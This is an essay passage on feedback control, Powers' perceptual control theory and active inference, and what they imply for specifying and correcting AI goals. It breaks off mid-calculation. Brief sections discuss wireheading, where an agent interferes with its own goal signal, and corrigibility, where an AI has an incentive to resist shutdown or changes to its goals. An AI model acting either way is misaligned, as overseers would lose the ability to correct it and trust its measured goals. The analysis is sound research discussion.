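# What control-theoretic accounts of agency imply for specifying and correcting AI objectives

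## What it means for an agent to control its perceptions

A thermostat is a familiar example of a controller, a system that acts to keep a perceived quantity near a chosen value despite other influences on that quantity. Engineers were building controllers long before the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed a general theory of them in 1948. He called it cybernetics and meant it to cover animals as well as machines. Two later theories take the idea furthest. In perceptual control theory, which William T. Powers developed from the 1950s on, an organism behaves in order to control what it perceives. In active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it senses. Both theories differ from the usual picture in AI research, in which an agent tries to maximise a score.

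In these theories, and in what follows, "control" means an agent's feedback control of its own perceptions. Writers on AI safety mostly use the word for human command over AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that "loss of control" usually refers to people's inability to constrain what an AI does.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat's sensor turns the warmth of the air into one signal, the perception, and the computation that produces this signal is the perceptual function. This function is trivial in a thermostat but can be more complex. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Marken gives the example of Romeo, who controls his distance from Juliet, which depends on both their locations. The number on the thermostat's dial is the reference, or set point, and the error is the reference minus the perception. The heat is the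 output, and the gain is the amount of output per unit of error. Anything else that changes the room's temperature, such as the weather, an open window or a crowd of guests, is a disturbance.

Most household thermostats simply switch the heating on and off. One that heats in proportion to the error is easier to analyse. Let d be the temperature that the room would have with no heating, and o the number of degrees that the heater adds. With p for the perception, r for the reference and G for the gain, the room and the thermostat each contribute an equation:

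p = d + o

o = G(r − p)

The two hold at the same time, since the temperature determines the heating while the heating determines the temperature. Solving them together gives

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

With the dial at 20 degrees and a gain of 9, a room that would sit at 10 degrees unheated settles at (180 + 10)/10, or 19 degrees. The error is 1 degree, so the heater supplies 9. If a cold night lowers the unheated temperature to 0, the room settles at 18, only one degree lower, because the heater's output doubles to 18. The system varies its output to keep the perceived temperature nearly constant.

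An outside observer can easily mistake control of a perception for a response to a stimulus. The thermostat has no sensor for the weather, but someone who recorded only the weather and the gas bill would conclude that the heating responds to the cold. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) thought that experimental psychologists were prone to this mistake. Consider a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, so that it turns its head to follow a passing bug. On Powers' account, the bird is keeping the bug's image still on its retina. The turn matches the bug's movement so closely that it looks like a finely calibrated response, but if the head keeps up, the image hardly moves and there is almost no stimulus to calibrate the turn. The precision of the turn comes from the geometry of the situation, and an observer can learn very little from it about the bird's nervous system.

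How well a loop works depends on its gain. Rearranging the equation above shows that the error equals (r − d)/(1 + G), which is the error the room would have with no heating, divided by one plus the gain. Boyd's lecture slides, *Feedback control systems*, give a similar example, in which an electric heater has to bring a plate to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. If an engineer sets the power in advance for a 70-degree room and the room is at 65, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. Adding feedback with a gain of 10 cuts the shortfall to 0.45 degrees, one eleventh of what it was. In Powers' experiments, practised subjects used a stick to hold a bar of light in position on a screen while a computer disturbed it at random. Their gain was higher, typically 30 or more, which is enough to cancel about 97 per cent of a disturbance.

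High gain can make a control system unstable, though. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against equating negative feedback, in which the output opposes the error, with stability. Suppose the thermostat has a gain of 9 and, after each reading, sets the heater and waits for the room to respond before taking another. If the room starts at 10 degrees, 10 below the target, the thermostat calls for 90 degrees of heating and the room goes to 100. It then calls for 720 degrees of cooling, and the errors keep growing. Powers analysed this problem and showed a remedy, which is to move the output only a fraction of the way towards its computed value at each step. For a gain of 9 the best fraction is a tenth, which takes the heater from 0 to 9 and the room to 19 degrees in a single step. With a fraction of a fifth or more, the temperature never settles. Marken states the general rule that the higher a system's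 gain, the more slowly it has to respond.

The second weakness, which matters more for what follows, is that the thermostat holds its reading steady rather than the room's temperature. As Powers put it, "Control systems control what they sense". Suppose that a lamp beside the sensor makes it read 5 degrees too high. On the 10-degree day, the reading settles at 19.5, closer to the reference than before, but the room drops from 19 degrees to 14.5. Boyd lists sensitivity to the sensor among the disadvantages of feedback. A share G/(1 + G) of any sensor error, nine tenths in this case, passes through to the room, whereas a heater on a fixed setting has no sensor to go wrong. Raising the gain therefore reduces the weather's effect on the room but slightly increases the lamp's. Engineers who want a warm room have to shield the sensor from everything except the room's temperature.

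### Rewards, utilities and maximisers

Most AI research starts from a different picture of what it is to have a goal. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error, the agent receives a number called a reward after it acts, and training pushes it towards behaviour that brings in more. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, uses a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the agent cannot be sure what will follow from an action a, it weights the utility U of each outcome x by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

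EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) U(x)

This sum is the action's expected utility. A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected score, whether the score is a reward or a utility, and no score is enough for it. For example, an even chance of 10 points or nothing has an expected score of 5, so a maximiser picks it over a certain 4.

A maximiser that earns a point for every degree will heat the room as far as the heater allows. One that earns points for closeness to 20 degrees will behave much like a good thermostat, so behaviour alone does not always distinguish the two. The difference is clearer in how they work. A maximiser has to compare the expected scores of possible actions, whereas the thermostat only subtracts one temperature from another and multiplies the result by nine.

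Powers illustrated the contrast with a rat that gets one food pellet for every so many presses of a lever. If the rat is controlling its rate of feeding, with a reference of, say, two pellets a minute, it should press 20 times a minute when each pellet takes ten presses and 40 times when each takes twenty. Experimenters do see rats press more when each pellet takes more presses. The same equation implies that free pellets should reduce the pressing, and stop it altogether once they arrive at two a minute. Powers cited observations that agree with this. An agent that simply maximised pellets, and found pressing effortless, would eat the free ones and keep pressing. The result is weaker evidence against maximisers in general, since a rat would also stop if its utility for food levelled off or it found pressing tiresome.

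### Reacting and planning

The thermostat is a reactive controller, which means it responds to present error and does not predict the effects of its actions. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), a text on software that spreads advertising budgets over time, uses the example of a car's speed to explain a more elaborate reactive controller, the standard industrial type. The controller adjusts the accelerator and brake according to the present gap between actual and target speed, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. It does well on most roads, but it cannot allow for a hill before the car starts to slow down.

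A planning controller uses a model of the world to choose actions that will keep future error small. To control a car's speed, for example, it predicts the speed over the next several seconds from engine power, gradient and traffic. The usual method is called model predictive control. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the controller estimates the present state, plans a sequence of actions over a limited horizon, carries out only the first, then measures again and makes a new plan. It discards the rest of the old plan because the new measurement contains information about whatever the model got wrong. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the method among the most widely applied in modern control.

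A planning thermostat with a weather forecast would start heating before a cold night arrived. It might choose the schedule with the smallest sum of squared predicted errors, (r − p₁)² + (r − p₂)² and so on up to its horizon. This makes the distinction between controllers and maximisers less clear, because the planning thermostat, unlike the wall thermostat, compares alternatives and picks the one with the best score, as a maximiser does. It still has a reference, though, and no schedule can do better than hitting that reference exactly.

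Prediction and search are separate additions to the basic loop, and a system can use a model to predict without searching through options. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on different kinds of optimisation, suggests that a guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world but still compute its course from a fixed formula, though it expresses some doubt about how real missiles work.

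The two theories of agency differ in whether control is purely reactive. Powers' theory describes organisms as hierarchies of reactive loops, in which higher loops set the references of lower ones. Active inference, which represents an agent's goals as probabilities over what it will observe, adds prediction. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a comparison by Parr and colleagues, who say that a perceptual prediction controls action in both theories, but only active inference makes action anticipatory. An argument that holds for a thermostat may therefore hold for Powers' loops but fail for active inference agents.

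### Specifying a goal and changing it

If an AI worked as a controller, what would its designer have to specify, and what would happen when someone later tried to change it?

To specify the wall thermostat, the designer needs only a perceptual function, a reference and a gain. They don't have to rank every possible state of the house, as they would to write a full utility function. The difficulty is in choosing the perceptual function, which may track the room's temperature on ordinary days but fail to when the lamp beside the sensor is on. The loop will then hold the wrong variable steady.

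The lamp affects the thermostat by accident, whereas wireheading is deliberate: an agent satisfies a goal signal by interfering with the signal or its inputs instead of bringing about what the designer wanted the signal to measure. Africa and Ting (2025) explain in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that the word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. A wall thermostat cannot wirehead in this sense because it has no way to move a lamp and no model to predict the effect of doing so, but a planning controller might have both.

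Turning the dial from 20 to 16 on the 10-degree day brings the room down to 15.4, and nothing in the equations opposes the change. Powers thought that organisms differ from machines in this respect, because a machine's user sets its reference from outside, while processes inside an organism set its references and nobody else can set them directly. An experimenter who wants a human subject to aim at a different mark has to persuade the subject. An artificial agent could resemble either, depending on where its references come from.

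Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, defined a corrigible AI as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as shutdown or a change of its goals, despite rational agents' default incentives to resist. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that many goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates even when it has only partly learned them. The wall thermostat has no such incentive because it represents neither its dial nor the person turning it. A planning controller may represent both, and can then predict how much error a new setting would cause, measured against its current reference.

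## Powers' theory: layered goals and how to detect them

A householder sets the thermostat's reference. Powers thought that no outsider can directly set an organism's references, so something inside the organism must set them. He proposed that most references are the outputs of other controllers. He published a first version of the theory with two colleagues in 1960 and a fuller one in his 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. In both, an organism is a stack of feedback loops, and every loop above the lowest layer acts only by setting references for the loops beneath it.

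### Loops that set the references of other loops

*A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) starts from the reflex loops that run between the muscles and the spinal cord. Each loop keeps a signal from the muscle near a reference value, so it resists any push on the limb. It would also resist the brain if the brain simply added its own force to the muscle. The paper proposes that the brain instead changes the loop's reference value. The reflex then moves the limb to a new position and holds it there as firmly as it held the old one.

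In the notation of the thermostat, with 1 for the lower loop and 2 for the upper, the upper loop's output is the lower loop's reference:

r₁ = G₂(r₂ − p₂)

o₁ = G₁(r₁ − p₁)

Only o₁ moves a muscle.

Powers and colleagues devised a demonstration that needs two people and no equipment. One person holds out an arm and is told to swing it down as fast as possible on feeling a push. The other rests a hand on top of the arm and suddenly pushes down. The arm first springs back up to where it was, and only then swings down. The reflex loops correct the push before the slower loop above them can change their references. The person cannot suppress the rebound, even though it moves the arm in the wrong direction.

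Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, gives the example of a soldier who points at a passing helicopter. If someone pushes the soldier's arm aside, it comes back, so a control loop is holding its position. Over several seconds, though, the arm drifts upwards and sideways with the helicopter, and the position loop does nothing to stop it. A second loop is controlling the angle between the arm and the soldier's line of sight by continually changing the reference for the arm's position. This second loop needs no information about the weight of the arm or the person pushing it, because the loop below deals with both. It must be slower, since it can only work with positions that the lower loop has had time to reach.

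In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed a different way of layering controllers, called subsumption. A comment on *Behavior*, the blogger Vaniver's summary of the 1973 book, explains the difference. When a subsumption robot meets an obstacle, its avoidance layer suspends the walking layer and drives the legs itself. In a robot on Powers' plan, the avoidance loop would change the reference for the direction of travel, and the walking loops would carry on with the new reference. The same avoidance loop could steer a robot on wheels. Powers' design also affects how such a machine can be corrected, because changing a reference low in the hierarchy only disturbs the loop above, which will tend to set the reference back.

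### From muscle effort to a view of the world

The 1973 book describes nine levels. Powers explained most of the lower ones with the example of a driver backing a car out of a driveway, and the same example can be extended to the top level.

| Level | What it perceives | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intensity | How strong a signal is | The amount of effort in the leg |
| 2. Sensation | A combination of intensities | The push of the foot |
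| 3. Configuration | An arrangement of sensations | The rear window centred in the mirror |
| 4. Transition | A rate of change | The speed of the car |
| 5. Sequence | Changes in a set order | Clutch down, lever into reverse, clutch slowly up |
| 6. Relationship | How separate things stand to each other | The gap between the car and a child on a bicycle |
| 7. Program | A branching set of steps | If the street is clear, back out; if not, wait |
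| 8. Principle | Something that many programs have in common | Safety before speed |
| 9. System concept | An organised whole | Being a responsible neighbour |

If the child rides closer, the sixth-level loop has an error and lowers the reference for the car's speed. The loops below then adjust the position of the foot and, through it, the effort in the leg. The lower levels are the means by which the driver achieves the goals set at the higher levels. Powers ordered the levels by dependence. A driver cannot control the car's speed without varying the push of the foot, but can push with the foot without controlling any speed.

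The evidence is strongest for the lowest levels of the hierarchy. Powers and colleagues found that people took about 0.3 seconds to react to an arrangement of spots on a screen, and 0.4 to 0.45 seconds when they had to perceive a sequence. They also asked people to follow an experimenter's finger as it traced a circle about once a second. When the finger stopped suddenly, the follower's finger carried on for nearly half a second, and practice did little to shorten the delay. When the experimenter's finger jerked away instead, the follower reacted much faster. Powers and colleagues took this as a sign that a slow loop controls sequences and a faster one below it controls positions. But someone predicting the circle from a model would overrun in the same way, so the demonstration does not show that the slow loop is purely reactive.

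Tremors are another kind of evidence for the theory. A control loop with too much gain for its speed oscillates, and slower loops should oscillate more slowly. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay about Powers, quotes his account, in which unstable first-level loops cause tremors at about ten cycles a second, second-level loops cause tremors at about three, as in Parkinson's disease, and third-level loops cause even slower ones. The reviewer had never seen a clearer explanation of tremors, but pointed out that the damage in Parkinson's disease is usually not where Powers located his second-level loops.

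The evidence for the higher levels is much thinner. The 1960 version of the theory had six levels, and Powers and his coauthors called their idea of the sixth "still rather vague" and had no demonstration of it. Vaniver notes in a summary that the book covers the top four levels in a single chapter, with little of the evidence that fills the earlier chapters. A 1979 paper in Powers' collection inserts a level for categories, with a warning that it might not survive, and later versions of the theory have eleven levels. In *Behaving Man*, a review of the book for *Science*, Lindsay (1974) placed "a sharp break in credibility at about level 6". He thought the first five levels could perhaps stand alone, but that by the last two the account no longer included neural signals or comparisons with a reference.

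Powers was confident only of the theory's general form. In a 1973 passage on *William T. Powers*, a page by the theory's international association (IAPCT), he wrote that he had probably made mistakes wherever he suggested what the levels contain, and hoped that others would correct them. The lack of evidence about the higher levels is awkward for AI because the goals designers most want to specify are abstract ones, such as honesty, which the book gives as an example of a principle, at level eight.

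### Hunger, reorganisation and learning

If every reference comes from the level above, the top level needs another source. Powers and colleagues proposed a separate control system, present from birth, that monitors what they called intrinsic signals. These measure the state of the body, including the quantities behind drives such as hunger, and heredity fixes their references. The output of this system is a change in the wiring of the other loops, which Powers called reorganisation. As a first approximation, the rate of change is proportional to the intrinsic error:

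rate of reorganisation = k × intrinsic error

A hungry rat in an unfamiliar box has a large intrinsic error, so its loops change quickly and more or less at random, which an observer sees as trial and error. When one of the changes produces behaviour that brings food, the error falls, the changes slow down, and the arrangement then in place survives without anything having to identify it as the right one. The 1960 paper calls the rate of change a rate of attempting to learn, because some environments contain nothing that would reduce the error.

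In 1960 Powers and his colleagues suggested that random reorganisation supplies the highest references as well as the wiring. By 1979 Powers was less definite. He said that the top references might be built in, or come from memory or somewhere else, and that his answer was essentially to ignore the problem.

As evidence for reorganisation, Powers and colleagues described an experiment, then in progress, in which people had to master five levels of skill in sequence. Reaction times became longer and more erratic just before they dropped to a new plateau, which Powers and colleagues attributed to rewiring. Other theories of learning could also account for this disruption. Lindsay thought reorganisation was the weakest part of the book. He asked how many ways there are to arrange 10¹¹ neurons into nine levels of feedback, and what share of those arrangements would work. Random search through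 so many possibilities explains very little without an estimate of how long it would take.

Powers later borrowed a better search method from the bacterium *E. coli*, which keeps swimming in one direction while conditions improve and turns in a random new direction when they get worse. Applied to a control system, the method keeps adjusting the loops in the same direction while the error is falling. In a simulation he published in 2008, fourteen loops for the joints of an arm learned to work together by reorganising. This partly answers Lindsay for limbs, but not for principles or system concepts.

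The reorganising system protects only what it senses, so it has the same weakness as the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor. Powers and colleagues gave the example of radiation, which can harm an organism without producing any intrinsic signal. In that case there is no error, so the system does not reorganise.

They also described a way for a loop to reach its goal without any action. In their model, each loop stores recordings of its past perceptions. The loop above selects a recording, which becomes the lower loop's reference, so the goal is a copy of an earlier experience. To explain memory and daydreams, they added an "imagination connection", which sends the reference back up as if it were a current perception. The upper loop's goal is then met at once, whatever is happening outside. This is useful for rehearsing a plan, but an animal that did it all the time would not survive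 long. They supposed that something adjusts the mixture of imagined and real perception, and invited suggestions about what it might be.

### The Test for the Controlled Variable

Everything an agent does has many effects, most of them irrelevant to its goals. The driver in the driveway moves the car, burns fuel and startles a cat. To find out which effects matter to the agent, Powers proposed what is now called the Test for the Controlled Variable.

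1. Guess a variable that the agent might be controlling, and define it precisely enough to measure.
2. Disturb the variable gently, and calculate how far it would move if the agent did nothing.
3. Compare that figure with how far it really moves. If the two are about the same, the guess is wrong.
4. If the variable moves much less than predicted, check that the agent's own action cancelled the disturbance. A variable may stay put because something has nailed it down.
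5. Block the agent's perception of the variable. If the agent really was controlling it, control should now fail.

If any step fails, the experimenter revises the guess and starts again. Even after a success, other kinds of disturbance are worth trying.

Powers estimated that a sideways force of one kilogram would lift the soldier's arm to about 30 degrees if it hung limp. If the soldier is standing at attention and the same force moves his arm only one degree, he is very likely controlling its position. Powers suggested that a variable is not under control if a disturbance has more than a tenth of its predicted effect. He said that most human control systems cancel 90 per cent of the disturbances within their range, and some cancel 99 per cent.

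A result in between often means that the guess was close. Suppose that a computer varies the height of a rectangle on a screen, and a person adjusts the width to keep the rectangle "the same size". The rectangle starts 6 units wide and 4 high, with an area of 24 and a perimeter of 20. When the height drops to 3, someone controlling the area will widen the rectangle to 8, and someone controlling the perimeter will widen it to 7. An experimenter who guessed the wrong variable would see it change a little more than it should if it were controlled, and could then test the other.

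Powers ran the Test on people with a screen that showed four short bars, which he called cursors, moving up and down. A separate random disturbance acted on each one, and a single handle moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. He asked his subjects to choose any cursor and hold it steady. To identify the chosen cursor from the data, he calculated a stability factor for each:

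S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

The expected variance is how much the cursor's position would vary if the handle and the disturbance moved independently. If they do, the observed variance is about the same and S is close to zero. If the handle is cancelling the disturbance, the cursor moves less than expected and S is negative. For the chosen cursor, S was typically between −4 and −9, so it moved only a fifth to a tenth as much as expected. For the other cursors, S was between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard destroyed control, but covering any of the others made no difference.

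Powers then asked his subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant. Most were baffled at first, but then found they could keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line. He counted 16 static quantities a person could control with the one handle, though only one at a time. The apparatus was the same in every case, so the choice of which quantity to control had to come from the subject.

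The Test cannot separate two variables that have moved together under every disturbance so far. With a gain of 9, the thermostat lets a cold night have only a tenth of its predicted effect on the room, so room temperature just passes the Test. The lamp beside the sensor hardly changes the reading but leaves the room several degrees colder, which shows that the thermostat was controlling the reading. An experimenter who never thought of using a lamp would have concluded that the thermostat was controlling room temperature, the goal its designer intended.

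### Why control hides cause and effect

The usual way to look for causes is to look for correlations, and control systems upset this method. The thermostat's equations give its output as

o = G(r − d) / (1 + G)

Suppose the gain is 99 and the dial is at 20. On a day when the unheated room would be at 0 degrees, the heater adds 19.8 degrees. On a day when it would be at 15, the heater adds 4.95. The room is at 19.8 degrees on the first day and 19.95 on the second, a difference that an ordinary wall thermometer would not show. Someone who studied the records would find that the heating follows the weather almost perfectly and that neither has any visible connection with the room's temperature. They might conclude that the heating does nothing and switch it off. In the discussion below Vaniver's summary, this puzzle is called Milton Friedman's thermostat, after the economist.

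Powers measured the same effect in his tracking experiments with a single cursor. In runs of about a minute, the cursor typically strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale. The correlation between the handle and the disturbance was normally above 0.99, and Powers himself often reached 0.998. The subjects could see the cursor but not the disturbance, yet the correlation between the cursor and the handle was normally below 0.1. A conventional analysis would therefore have ruled out the cursor, even though it was the only thing the subjects were responding to.

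In another version, he asked the participant to move the cursor slowly in a regular pattern. The cursor moved regularly, but the handle moved irregularly because it was also cancelling the disturbance. Someone who recorded only the handle would have missed the pattern.

Powers also changed the link between handle and cursor so that moving the handle a given distance had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. The subjects adjusted their movements to compensate, and most noticed nothing. A graph of handle position against disturbance was now a smooth curve, which an experimenter could have mistaken for a law of human responses, but it was the inverse of the formula Powers had put into the computer. In a more extreme version, the link reversed direction near the centre of the screen, where the subjects' corrections would have made errors worse. They skipped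 quickly across that region and controlled the cursor normally on either side, though a few complained that the handle was broken.

Powers made a similar point about animal experiments. In a 1959 study by Verhave, a rat had to press a lever eight times within a set interval to avoid a shock, and the interval ranged from 15 seconds to 5 minutes. His model assumed that the rat presses at a rate proportional to the probability of a shock. It had two adjustable constants and matched the observed rates to within about one press a minute. The same constants fit the rates of a second rat equally well, though that rat had to press only once per interval.

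Powers concluded that the model's apparent success revealed little about the rat's nervous system, writing, "The more precise the data the less it will mean!" When he altered the imaginary rat's sensitivity to shocks by 1,400 per cent, its rate of pressing changed by only 37 per cent. The apparatus largely dictated the result, so rats with very different nervous systems would have behaved in much the same way.

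### Could enough loops imitate anything?

That lesson also applies to the evidence for the hierarchy. In 1986 Marken gave six volunteers two paddles and asked them to keep three lines on a screen 2 centimetres apart while a computer disturbed the lines. A model with a hierarchy of loops matched their movements with a correlation close to 0.99. But any person or model that controls the lines well must produce movements that cancel the disturbance, whatever their internal structure. Powers reported that one of his own three-level models was almost indistinguishable from a human subject in the task with the reversed handle. The high correlation is strong evidence that people were controlling the lines, but much weaker evidence about the number or arrangement of their loops.

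A further problem, according to the Slate Star Codex review, is that the higher levels are unprovable and unfalsifiable. The review uses Lenin as an example. If he is controlling for communism, he should find another way to promote it when someone hides his pen and paper. If he doesn't, a defender of the theory can say that he was really controlling for social status, and that being a revolutionary was only one way to get it.

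Powers came close to conceding that his program level lets the theory accommodate any behaviour. He compared that level to a computer and wrote that it can behave like any conceivable organisation, including a machine that merely responds to stimuli. The Test partly answers this objection, because an experiment could refute the claim that Lenin was controlling his output of pamphlets, and could also refute whatever claim replaced it. But the objection succeeds against the general claim that all behaviour is control, because no experiment could refute that claim when another controlled variable can always be proposed.

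The theory has never had a large following in psychology. Lindsay compared the book's ambition with that of Wiener's *Cybernetics*. In a 2015 letter printed with his review, he said Powers' work had been neither mainstream psychology nor mainstream AI. He recalled feeling, around the time of the review, that people misunderstood and undervalued it. According to the Slate Star Codex review, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn praised the work, but only a handful of people now continue it. Some are therapists, who use a treatment based on the theory to help patients with conflicting goals.

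### Robots and AI systems

Lindsay wanted to see a walking robot built to Powers' blueprint. Engineers have since used hierarchies of perceptual controllers to run wheeled rovers, robot arms and a self-balancing robot. A simulated hierarchy of five simple loops can keep a pole upright on a moving cart without a model of how the pole will fall. These machines support the lower levels of the theory, where the evidence was already good. Engineers still use planning in robotics, and the robot maker Boston Dynamics has said its robots use model predictive control.

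Nobody seems to have published an application of the full Test to a modern AI system, although Powers said it would work "with anything that behaves". In some ways software would be an easier subject than a soldier, because an experimenter can block one input exactly and restart the system from the same state for every disturbance. Choosing the variable would be much harder, because the interesting candidates, such as a user's approval or the truth of an answer, have no agreed measure. Without one, nobody can calculate how far a disturbance should move them.

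The closest work to the Test in AI research is *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. From this definition they derive a procedure for finding agents in data, in which the experimenter alters the rules that connect actions to outcomes and looks for parts of the system whose own rules change in response. They apply it to worked examples, mostly to correct other researchers' causal diagrams of machine learning set-ups, and do not test it on large deployed models.

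The two methods give different results for the thermostat. It passes Powers' Test for its own reading, but if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it is therefore not an agent, though the thermostat together with its designers is one, since they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose training is over. The training process would have produced a different system if actions had different effects, but the finished system, with its settings frozen, generally does not adapt. Powers' Test can still be informative about such a system because it depends only on what the system holds steady now.

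## Active inference: goals written as predictions

In Powers' theory, a reference is a single value, such as two food pellets a minute, whereas a goal in active inference is a set of probabilities. The agent has a model that predicts what it will sense, and some of these predictions describe what it wants. An agent that wants a warm room predicts a warm room, keeps predicting it when the room is cold, and acts until the prediction comes true.

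### A principle about things and a theory about agents

Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical description of things that persist, is easy to confuse with active inference, his theory of how agents perceive and act.

The principle starts from the fact that a living thing occupies only a few of the physical states it could be in. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, give the example of a fish, which has to keep its sensations within the range that water produces. The measure of how improbable a sensation is for a given creature is its surprisal:

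surprisal = −ln P(o | m)

Here o is the observation, m is the kind of creature and ln is the natural logarithm. An observation with probability 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.01, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. Being out of water is improbable for a fish, so a fish that keeps its average surprisal low stays in the water.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to anything that keeps a stable boundary with its surroundings, "from rocks to rockstars". On their account, to exist as a distinct thing is to gather evidence for a model of those surroundings. This does not mean that a rock has beliefs. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) puts the claim more carefully, saying that particles "will look as if" they are avoiding departures from their preferences. Because the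 description fits anything that persists, critics call it a tautology, and an engineer cannot use it to determine what is inside a particular robot.

Active inference makes a claim about how a system works internally, so it could be false of a given animal or machine. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment, told Filan in the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that neuroscientists now largely accept that brains predict their sensory input, but disagree about whether the same machinery produces action. Kulveit also suspected that trying to explain everything with the free energy principle might be too ambitious.

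### Two ways to remove a prediction error

An agent usually cannot calculate surprisal, because it would have to consider every possible hidden cause of what it senses. Active inference substitutes a quantity that it can calculate, the variational free energy:

F = KL[Q(s) || P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

The hidden state s is whatever the agent cannot observe directly, such as the true temperature of a room. Q(s) is the agent's current belief about s, and P(s | o) is the belief that perfect reasoning from the observation o would produce. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than the surprisal.

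An agent can lower F by revising its belief, which is perception, or by changing what it observes, which is action. Kulveit's example is someone who predicts they will soon be holding a cup of tea. Their hand is empty, so the prediction is wrong. They can drop the prediction or pick up the cup.

A simplified version for a single temperature shows how the two interact. If all the uncertainty follows bell curves, then apart from constants

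F = ½[a(o − μ)² + b(μ − η)²]

where o is the thermometer reading, μ is the agent's best estimate of the temperature and η is its prior, the temperature it expected before looking. The weights a and b are precisions, which express the agent's confidence in the thermometer and in the prior. Suppose that the agent expects 20 degrees, the thermometer reads 16, and the two precisions are equal. The best estimate is 18, halfway between, and no further revision of the estimate can reduce F. Heating the room can, and once the reading reaches 20 both errors are gone.

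If the agent had no confidence in its prior, b would be zero. The agent would then set its estimate to 16, leaving no error and so no reason to heat the room. The same would happen more slowly if the prior adjusted to experience, because after enough cold days the agent would come to expect 16. To want warmth, the agent has to hold the prior fixed. Kulveit told Filan that the original literature calls such expectations "fixed priors" and gave body temperature as an example. Evolution set the expected value, and a cold person cannot learn to expect a lower one. Without any fixed priors, an agent would explore a little and then make its surroundings more predictable, which is the source of the "dark room" objection to the theory.

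Fixed priors resemble the intrinsic references in Powers' theory in that heredity sets both. Kulveit guessed at how a few fixed priors could lead to more complicated wants. For example, someone might learn that people who are comfortable outdoors at 10 degrees are usually wearing a sweater. Because they have a fixed expectation of staying warm, they would then predict that they will be wearing a sweater, and this learned prediction would work as a goal.

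Filan questioned whether one principle could cover both beliefs and desires, since a belief that disagrees with the world is supposed to change, while a desire is supposed to make the agent change the world. Kulveit replied that the agent assumes the desired future and infers what its muscles are most likely to be doing on the way there. In the simplified formula, a prediction is a desire if it is strong and learning cannot alter it. A designer therefore has to decide which of an AI's predictions to exempt from learning.

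### A standard controller derived from active inference

Baltieri and Buckley showed that, with a strong enough prior, active inference reproduces the PID controller, the most common type of industrial controller and the type in the earlier example of a car's speed. It is named after its responses to present error (proportional), accumulated error (integral) and change in error (derivative).

Their derivation begins with an agent whose model of the world is simple and usually false. According to the model, the car's speed returns quickly to the target by itself. The agent is so confident of this that its estimate of the speed settles on the target, whatever the speedometer reads. Perception can then do nothing about the gap between the reading and the target, which leaves action. Baltieri and Buckley also assume that the agent expects each unit of action to raise the reading, its rate of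 change and its acceleration by one unit each. Lowering F by small steps then gives

rate of change of action = a₀(η − o) + a₁(η′ − o′) + a₂(η″ − o″)

One prime marks a rate of change and two mark an acceleration. For a constant target, η′ and η″ are zero. The equation is a standard way of writing a PID controller, with a₀, a₁ and a₂ as the integral, proportional and derivative gains. In active inference the same three numbers are precisions, so an agent with more confidence in its sensor corrects errors more forcefully.

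Baltieri and Buckley tested a version without the derivative term on a simulated car with a target of 10 km/h. When they added an outside force, such as wind, that the agent's model did not include, the speed soon returned to the target. Letting the controller adjust its own precisions made it counter disturbances faster but also made the car's speed fluctuate more. They also changed the target, and, as with the thermostat's dial, no term in the equations counteracted the change. The car adopted the new speed almost at once if the agent's confidence in its prior was very high, and more gradually if it was lower.

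The derivation depends on strong assumptions and is not evidence that animals work this way. It does show that active inference includes purely reactive controllers as a special case. The simulated car has a model but does not use it to compare possible futures.

### Scoring plans by risk and ambiguity

An agent that plans has to judge observations it has not yet made. In active inference it gives each plan a score called the expected free energy and prefers plans with low scores:

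G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) || P*(o)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

- π is the plan, a sequence of actions.
- Q(o | π) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan, according to its model.
- P*(o) is the preference distribution, the probabilities that encode what the agent wants to observe.
- P(o | s) is the probability of each observation when the world is in state s.
- H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one outcome is possible.
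- E is an average over the states that the agent expects under the plan, Q(s | π).

The first term is the plan's risk, which measures how far the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones. The second is its ambiguity, which is high when the plan leads to places where the senses are uninformative. Friston and colleagues give the example of a dark room, where turning on the lights removes the ambiguity.

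Suppose that an agent prefers a warm room with probability 0.9 and a cold one with probability 0.1. It has a perfect thermometer, so ambiguity is zero. One plan gives warmth with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.99. Their risks are

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

0.99 ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.071

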